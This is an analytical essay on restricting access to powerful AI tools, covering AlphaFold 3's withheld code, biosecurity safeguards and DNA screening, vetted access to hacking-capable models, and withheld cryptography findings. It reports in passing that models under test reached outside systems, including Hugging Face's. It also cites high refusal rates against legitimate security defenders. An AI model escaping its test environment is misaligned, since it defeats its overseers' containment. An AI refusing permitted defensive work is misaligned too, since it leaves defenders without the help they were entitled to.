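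DeepMind lets users publish, share and adapt AlphaFold 3's predictions if they tell recipients that Google's terms still apply. The terms forbid anyone to use the predictions to train a similar model or to run them through docking software, which estimates how drug molecules attach to a protein. Some recipients pass these conditions on. For example, CAMEO, a site that compares prediction methods, warns visitors in its *Terms and Conditions* that AlphaFold 3's predictions come with their own terms. But Google has no obvious way to detect someone using a downloaded structure in docking software on a private computer.

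### Drug discovery or biosecurity

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for these restrictions. The Decoder quoted Pushmeet Kohli, the company's head of AI science, on the need to give scientists access while "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The bans on new compounds, docking and commercial use fit this reason, since they hinder rival drug companies but do little to stop someone who wants to study a dangerous virus.

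DeepMind's safety document gives little support to the idea that the model was too dangerous to release. After the company consulted more than 50 experts, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the model "can be safely released". They found that it posed no materially greater risk than other readily available structure-prediction tools. AlphaFold 3 doesn't design new proteins, and the public Protein Data Bank already contained structures from many viruses. The server blocked a small number of viral protein sequences, but Griffin and colleagues presented this as a trial of filtering for more powerful future models. DeepMind hoped to share the lessons, though it doesn't seem to have published how well the filter worked.

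The document accompanied the launch of the server and didn't separately cover what would change if people could run the model without the filter, so it is weaker evidence that DeepMind thought the weights were safe to share. But within a week of publication, the company promised to share them, which would be hard to explain if it had withheld them because it thought they were dangerous.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the missing code by telling Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when it allows authors to withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case.

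### The open letter

Ten researchers wrote to *Nature* in protest, and Retraction Watch reported the letter on 14 May. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, mainly objected that other scientists couldn't check the results or build on the model.

One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After publication, the daily limit made it hard to test the model on a large scale. Nobody outside the companies could test its predictions for new drug-like molecules at all, although these were among the paper's central claims. In their letter, the ten estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said that this amount of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website, not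 a scientific paper.

A hosted service can meet the demand for checking better than the letter suggests. While AlphaFold 3 was available only through the server, Elofsson tested it in the 2024 round of a long-running competition to predict unpublished structures, and reported the results in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Outsiders can run such tests without the code if the service accepts the molecules they want to test. DeepMind could have answered much of the first complaint by letting a few independent chemists submit new compounds.

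It is much harder to build on a model through a website. Nobody can use AlphaFold Server to train the model further, for example. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that developers had made 253 of them, about one in five, by further training an existing model. Seven of those started from AlphaFold 2.

More than 650 scientists had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* later put the number at over 1,000. *Nature* defended itself in an editorial on 22 May. According to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, the journal argued that publishing research by companies helps people share and verify knowledge. The journal also argued that its editors may decide whether authors must release all their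 code. The article replied that it was unclear how anyone could verify research without the tools.

DeepMind had already given in by 14 May, when boboviz (2024) reported in *AlphaFold 3*, a thread on a protein-research forum, that the team was doubling the daily limit to 20 and would release the code for academic use within six months. The scientists got this promise within six days of publication, whereas Udio's users got only 48 hours to save their songs. The scientists were probably in a stronger position because DeepMind wanted their recognition and many of them knew how to build a replacement.

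### The release and the substitutes

DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, so the restriction had lasted six months and three days. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use. To get the weights, researchers must name their non-commercial organisation on a request form, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*. Google decides whether to approve each request, usually within two or three working days.

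Each applicant's weights file contains a unique identifier, and Google keeps a record of who received which file. If somebody posted a copy on a file-sharing site, Google could trace it to the original applicant unless someone had removed the identifier. The server's filter for viral sequences doesn't apply to downloaded copies.

The terms were unclear even to some people who wanted to obey them. In *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, SuhasSrinivasan (2024) asked on the project's GitHub page whether the docking ban also covered the downloadable version. A project member replied that the team would have to consult its lawyers.

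Meanwhile, other developers had been building their own versions. In June 2024 Callaway (2024), in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, reported that several groups were trying. The results arrived soon afterwards:

| Date | What became available | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | 4 |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 itself, for non-commercial use | 6 |
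| November 2024 | Boltz-1, from MIT, for any use | 6 |
| October 2025 | a preview of OpenFold3, from an academic and industrial consortium | 17 |

Kasianov, in *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*, also lists a version by Ligo Biosciences among the early alternatives, and Drug Discovery Online (2025) adds ByteDance's Protenix. These models differ in accuracy, so a substitute might not match AlphaFold 3. But Boltz-1 was fully open and companies could use it, as Ouyang explained in MIT's announcement, so Isomorphic's rivals had a usable alternative about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared.

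These developers could work from the published description and public data, so they didn't need a leaked copy of AlphaFold 3, and the ban on training similar models with its predictions didn't stop them. If the model had been dangerous, publishing the method in such detail would have undone much of the benefit of withholding the weights.

DeepMind has since followed a similar course with AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic variants. It offered a hosted service and later released the weights under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which also forbid commercial use. Isomorphic has kept a newer drug-design system to itself and its partners.

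### Safeguards on biological tools in 2026

AlphaFold 3 only predicts the shape of a molecule the user already has. Some other tools design new proteins or predict how mutations would change a virus, which could help a vaccine developer but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), no binding law or common standard requires developers of biological models to reduce this risk.

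Few developers take precautions voluntarily. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the leading general-purpose language models but in only 1.4%, or about 17, of the other models in its survey. Apparently only one of those 17 filters requests or results while it runs. The survey relied mainly on AI systems reading published papers, so it may have missed safeguards that developers didn't describe. The low figure is also less alarming because some models, such as a tool that predicts how well an enzyme digests starch, don't need safeguards. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological models pose no substantial risk.

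One precaution is to leave hazardous data out of training. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, lists this among its options. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, and of the downloadable version of the protein model ESM3 excluded certain viral sequences. This made the models worse at tasks that someone could misuse, but they still worked well in general. Anyone who has the weights can recover some of the lost ability by training the model further on the missing data, so leaving data out protects a hosted model better than a downloadable one.

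NTI's newer proposal is for managed access, which means giving a capability only to vetted users under conditions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels of risk. Developers would release only tools at the lowest level to everyone. Users of the others would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at higher levels. This is structured access applied to biology, and a developer who hosts a tool could use lighter checks than one who hands over the weights.

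The lighter checks matter for fairness because a researcher at a small institute in a poor country may find it harder to prove their credentials than one at Harvard. They may also lack the computers to run a large model. Hosting could help with both problems. But the developer has to pay for it, and is often a university group that can't afford to run a service for years, so Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide cheap computing for hosting.

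*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to verify customers and look for suspicious transactions. A university would vouch for its researchers, and the host would compare their results with known pathogens and watch for odd patterns over time. If a result looked concerning and didn't fit the user's stated project, the host could hold it until somebody had reviewed it. A flu vaccine researcher who generated something resembling a viral protein would soon get the result back, while someone who claimed to study mitochondria would have to explain why they had generated it. UK Biobank's experience with borrowed logins suggests that universities would also need to check who is using each account.

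AI companies already run some vetted-access programmes. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers access to DeepMind's latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. The companies have more than 15 such partnerships, but they don't report refusal or misuse rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the vetting works.

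General-purpose AI may weaken all these schemes. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warned that such systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers, public data and open software. Human specialists took four months to produce Chai-1. If an AI agent could do similar work in a week, a host would gain much less time by withholding a dangerous tool.

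### Returning a result without the sequence

A host could also limit what vetted users take away. Suppose a chemist wants an enzyme that breaks down a plastic. A confined service could design 10,000 candidates, rank them, have a laboratory make the best 50 and report that number 17 worked fastest. The chemist would get that enzyme's sequence only if a reviewer approved its release.

The service could not show the sequence even briefly, because re-recording works better on sequences than on songs. A protein of 300 amino acids can be written as 300 letters, so anyone who sees it on a screen can make a perfect copy by photographing it or by writing it out in about five minutes.

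A service can usefully withhold sequences only if it generates them. Users who submit their own sequences for ranking already have the one that ranks highest. AlphaFold 3 users also supply their own sequences, so DeepMind had none to withhold. DeepMind could have reported only whether two molecules bind and withheld the detailed structure. That would have made the model less useful to biologists, but knowing whether the molecules bind might have been enough for a malicious user.

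The chemist in this example couldn't adjust the enzyme, test it in their own laboratory or publish enough for others to repeat the work. They would also have to tell the host what they were working on, which a company might refuse to do. Somebody eventually has to manufacture the enzyme, so the host must either release the sequence or become the manufacturer.

Confinement is more practical in the early stages, because the 9,999 unsuccessful candidates never need to leave the platform and a reviewer has only one sequence to check. UK Biobank has the same advantage, but a checker there can recognise a table of patient records, whereas Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can yet reliably tell from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous. The protein reviewer might have to rely mainly on who was asking and why.

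Hanke and colleagues suggest putting high-risk models and data in trusted research environments, as health researchers do with patient records. Microsoft has already done something similar for a study that tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past the checks that DNA suppliers use. Its researchers published their findings in *Science* but made some of the data and tools available only through tiered access, run with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS. Other scientists can learn what the study found without receiving material that would help somebody evade the checks, but must apply for access to verify it fully.

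### Checking orders for DNA

A design can't infect or poison anyone until someone makes it. Laboratories usually order DNA from a specialist company, and many of these companies check orders against known dangerous sequences. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have committed to doing so.

This check has a big advantage over confinement because the order goes to the supplier whether the design came from a hosted service, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Tidal's ban on AI music has the same advantage over Suno's download cap. Legitimate researchers also lose less, since they can study and publish a design freely and face a check only when they want to make it.

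Suppose a hosted tool lets through one harmful request in 100, and a DNA supplier misses one harmful order in 20. If the two checks fail independently, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both. A person who uses an open-weight model avoids the first check and gets past the supplier one time in 20. Once good open-weight substitutes exist, improving the supplier's check therefore does more to stop a determined person than improving the host's.

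The checks probably don't fail independently, though, because both often rely on similarity to known pathogens and toxins. A harmful design that resembled nothing in the databases could pass both. Microsoft's study showed that AI tools could produce sequences that suppliers' software missed. Hanke and colleagues report that developers patched the software, and that the redesigned proteins weren't active enough in laboratory tests. These results are reassuring about the tools in the study, but design methods are improving quickly.

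A better check would predict what a sequence does instead of looking at what it resembles. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* reports that this is a long-term goal for DeepMind, which considers it an open technical problem. In the meantime, the company is trying to adapt its SynthID watermark so that suppliers could recognise AI-generated sequences and examine them more closely. NTI has developed a metadata standard for telling suppliers what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do, according to its vice-president Yassif. Both ideas depend on designers cooperating, because a person with bad intentions could choose a model that adds no watermark or lie about the sequence's purpose.

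Screening can also miss DNA that is not ordered from a company that screens. Griffin and colleagues mention benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, which could reduce orders to those companies. A supplier also usually knows only what a customer has ordered, while the host of a design tool may know that the same person tried forty versions of a request it had refused.

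## Models that find software flaws: when the output is knowledge

DNA suppliers can refuse an order for a dangerous protein design, but there is no similar checkpoint for software flaws. Someone who learns of a mistake in a program that thousands of hospitals use can write an exploit, code that uses the mistake to break in. This is single-copy harm, because one person with the knowledge can be enough to cause it. But the program's maker needs the same knowledge to fix the mistake, so a model that finds flaws is useful only if its findings reach somebody. Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on deciding who should receive them.

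### Who gets which model

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, at the same price. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for people doing security or biomedical work, who have to apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

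Access was much narrower in the spring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let makers of critical software fix flaws before attackers got similar models. By June it had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

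Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that users lost access to Mythos 5, the June version, because of export controls. Anthropic later restored it for a set of American organisations with the US government's approval. A company can withdraw a hosted model in this way, but users will still know about the flaws they have already found with it.

Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

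| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

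OpenAI opened its programme to a wider group from the start. The company says it verifies people's identity and then has its models refuse fewer of their security requests, while still restricting requests that could cause real damage. In August 2026 it expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, to two tiers. A month later it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model that the company trained to find and confirm flaws only in the systems a researcher has named.

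### What the programmes control

Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and protects their logins against phishing. These measures would have made it harder to borrow an account, as people did at UK Biobank, though a tester could still let a colleague use a logged-in laptop.

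By default, approved users may work on their own organisation's systems and look for flaws independently, for instance through bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting them. They need separate approval from Anthropic to work for clients. Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also requires customers to let it keep records of their use of Mythos models, normally for 30 days, although some have exemptions. This gives it time to notice unusual activity on an account. But if somebody finds a flaw and waits two months to use it, the record connecting them to it may already have been deleted.

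Anthropic and OpenAI both practise managed access to a model, but neither seems to stop approved users from taking its findings elsewhere. A bank's security team can copy Mythos's answers into an email or a report. Anthropic does restrict what a security firm's clients may receive. The firm must review its results before handing them over, and clients can't see the model's raw answers. OpenAI wants participants to "share what they discover".

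Controlling a model's users also doesn't contain the model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models under test have reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### Why a flaw is hard to keep in

A user has to record a song to take it off Udio, but may only have to remember a software flaw to take it off a platform. Many flaws fit in a sentence, such as "this program doesn't check who is asking before it deletes a record". A user could repeat that sentence to someone else even if the provider blocked copying and downloads.

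Defenders also have to export the fix. The software's maker sends a corrected version, or patch, to everyone who uses the program, including attackers, who can compare it with the old version to work out what was wrong. This used to require scarce expertise. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them on its own. It also succeeded with eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code.

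Attackers can sometimes see a fix before users can install it. Firefox is open source, so its developers may publish corrected code before the next update ships. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so an attacker could do this without a provider to refuse or record the request.

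A software maker can narrow this gap by publishing the corrected code and the update together. But it can't make a hospital install the update, and until the hospital does, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw while patients remain unprotected.

### Four ways to hand over a finding

A company could still limit how much each user learns. If a model found a flaw in an appointment system that 3,000 hospitals use, the company could do at least four things with the finding.

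| Design | Use to defenders | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings to vetted users | high: they can confirm the flaw, fix it and look for others like it | everything, through any of those users |
| Fixes only | high if the fix works, but harder to check | the fix, and whatever someone can infer from it |
| A yes-or-no answer | low: they can avoid or disconnect the system but not repair it | little from one answer, a lot from many |
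| Review before disclosure | high once the maker has shipped a fix, none before | little until then, unless the maker leaks |

When people can see full findings, the risk of a leak depends on how many of them see each flaw, not on how many belong to the programme. Suppose each person who sees a flaw has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on. If five engineers see it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 0.5%. If 75 people see it, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance is about 7%. A company with 75 approved testers would therefore be safer showing each finding to only a few of them.

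In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues for giving people fixes instead of direct access to the model. It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. The risk is much lower, it says, if users can receive only a particular result, such as a patch or an alert. Security companies are therefore building Mythos 5 into products that run it in the background. A hospital's IT department could get a list of suggested patches from one of these products but couldn't ask it for an exploit.

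This is a good way to let more people benefit from a restricted model, but it's less effective at keeping the flaw secret. A patch points to the faulty code, and Epoch AI's result suggests that an open-weight model can sometimes identify the flaw from there. Anthropic's own scanning service, Claude Security, gives the type and severity of each flaw as well as a patch. Revealing this matters little when only the customer runs the program, but it matters more for open-source code, which a customer can copy from a project that thousands of others depend on. Anthropic says the service is for code its customers own, but it didn't explain in the August announcement how it checks this.

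A yes-or-no service would help a hospital choose between two suppliers, but its answers could also reveal where a flaw is. If users could submit any part of a program and ask whether it contained the flaw, each answer could rule out half of the remaining code. Twenty answers would then be enough to find one faulty line among a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Real flaws often involve several distant lines, which would make the search slower. The service would still have to accept only whole programs and limit the number of questions. Even then, an attacker would learn from a single "yes" which program was worth studying.

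Security researchers have long practised review before disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes nothing until a fix is ready. Anthropic worked with Mozilla in this way after Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. This seems to me the best of the four designs for software that many organisations share, because the 3,000 hospitals need only a working update and don't have to know about the flaw.

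The difficulty is capacity, as it was with output checking at UK Biobank. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla has paid engineers, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program at weekends may receive 400 reports and fix ten, leaving the other 390 in an inbox that somebody could break into.

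### The cryptography statement of 5 December

When an encryption method has a mathematical weakness, everyone who uses it has to switch to another. No single maker can patch the weakness, because the method is part of thousands of different products. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

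The companies disclosed far less than a software researcher normally would. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, they say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They don't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings inside the companies and are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

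The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the call that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which doesn't mention the findings. Three days later, two of the eight, Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries.

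Anthropic had been much more open in the summer, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Mythos Preview helped researchers weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and find a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The company apparently decides how much to publish partly by whether anyone could use the result to do damage now. That is sensible, but outsiders have to trust its judgement of the risk.

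Withholding the method forces an attacker to repeat the research. The remedy, switching to post-quantum algorithms, also reveals less than a software patch, which an attacker can compare with the old code to find the flaw. The threat from quantum computers already gave organisations a reason to switch, so a bank that does so doesn't show which of its old algorithms is weak or why.

But a rival laboratory can still learn from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Since two companies found them separately, it also has reason to think that a third could. Researchers will spend much more on a problem when they know it has a solution. The laboratory can also narrow its search, because the companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the main American post-quantum standards.

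Each further reassurance reveals a little more about the weaknesses, like another answer from the yes-or-no service. The companies also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind several of the new standards. This probably calmed some of the people who were switching to those standards, but it also let everyone else rule out one possibility.

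Saying so little also had a downside. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. Most readers cannot check this, but the US government is better placed to, because the companies reported the weaknesses to it and have worked closely with it since. A provider can therefore get some outside review without publishing the method.

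Secrecy also can't protect everything while systems switch to a new algorithm. If one of the weaknesses makes it possible to read encrypted messages, an attacker could record traffic today and decrypt it after working out the method. Replacing the algorithm next year would protect new messages but not the recorded ones.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model or a finding helps only until someone else can offer the same thing unrestricted. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this delay with a general index of AI ability. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

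The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Substitutes for AlphaFold 3 took about as long, appearing four to six months after its publication.

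Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may better predict how it would handle unfamiliar software. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the lag behind the best existing model longer.

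These figures describe general ability, but hacking ability may spread faster. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed them at turning flaws into exploits. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks gave those partners some time to prepare, but most organisations need longer than that to test and install an important update.

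Keeping the best American models on controlled platforms therefore gives defenders a lead of something like two to six months, and perhaps more for the hardest tasks. Delays can easily use up that lead. Suppose a software company has 93 days. It waits two weeks for Red Team Access and spends 30 days finding and fixing flaws, and then its customers take 60 days to install the update. The total is 104 days, which leaves 11 days when attackers could find the same flaws on unprotected systems. If Defense Access is enough for the work and Anthropic approves it in two days, the total falls to 92 days, and the customers finish one day before the lead ends.

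Installing the fixes takes longest in this example, and an AI company has almost no control over it. The blogger jyn argued in September that cheap open-weight models meant Project Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that deploying fixes was now the hard part, since AI can find and write them quickly. In August, more than 100 companies had given a similar warning in an open letter, which said that defenders had a "limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which covered the letter, put that window at months.

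Time is tighter still for cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The end of June is 207 days after their announcement, which would be early enough if an open-weight model took eight months to find the same weaknesses, but too late if it took four. How much time they have is uncertain, because the companies haven't said when the weaknesses were discovered and the models that found them aren't public. They also concede that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so another laboratory could find the weaknesses without an open-weight model.

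### Who decides, and who is left out

Critics object that these programmes give a few companies too much power over everyone else's security. Security Point Break (2026) describes private AI laboratories as gatekeepers that decide who gets the next generation of tools and on what conditions. It quotes Justin Beals, the founder of Strike Graph, who thinks a controlled rollout is the right instinct but says that "opacity is not a security strategy".

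The more immediate complaint comes from defenders whose work the safeguards block. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. One of them, Helton, writes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he was surprised when Anthropic's coding tool refused a request as an apparent breach of its rules. Anthropic approved him for its verification programme a few days after he registered. A researcher can usually tolerate such a delay, but it would be serious for a hospital under attack.

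Small firms have more difficulty qualifying for the higher tiers. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers, among other conditions. These conditions are a reasonable way to keep out criminals using a newly formed company, but they also exclude capable start-ups. They probably exclude more people in countries where such certificates are expensive relative to wages.

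The companies have responded mostly by widening access. Individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The products that return only patches are meant for organisations that might never qualify to use Mythos directly. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits help people use the companies' own models, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking hundreds of suggested patches.

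OpenAI tells applicants that asking for identification and professional details won't prevent all misuse, and that these checks work alongside its other safeguards. The case for vetting is that it can delay many attackers while helping more defenders. Neither company appears to have published the figures needed to test this, such as how many applicants it refused and how many approved users it later removed.

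Publishing those figures would also address part of Beals's complaint without revealing any software flaws. The companies have a weaker answer to concerns about their control over access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and there doesn't seem to be an independent appeal. The company doesn't decide alone on applications for Specialized Access, because the US government helps review them. But that does little to reassure an electricity company in Brazil, which then depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign business.

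Defenders whom both companies turn away can still run Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 on their own computers without approval, and so can their attackers. By Raschka's measure, these models are about three months behind the best that vetted defenders can get.
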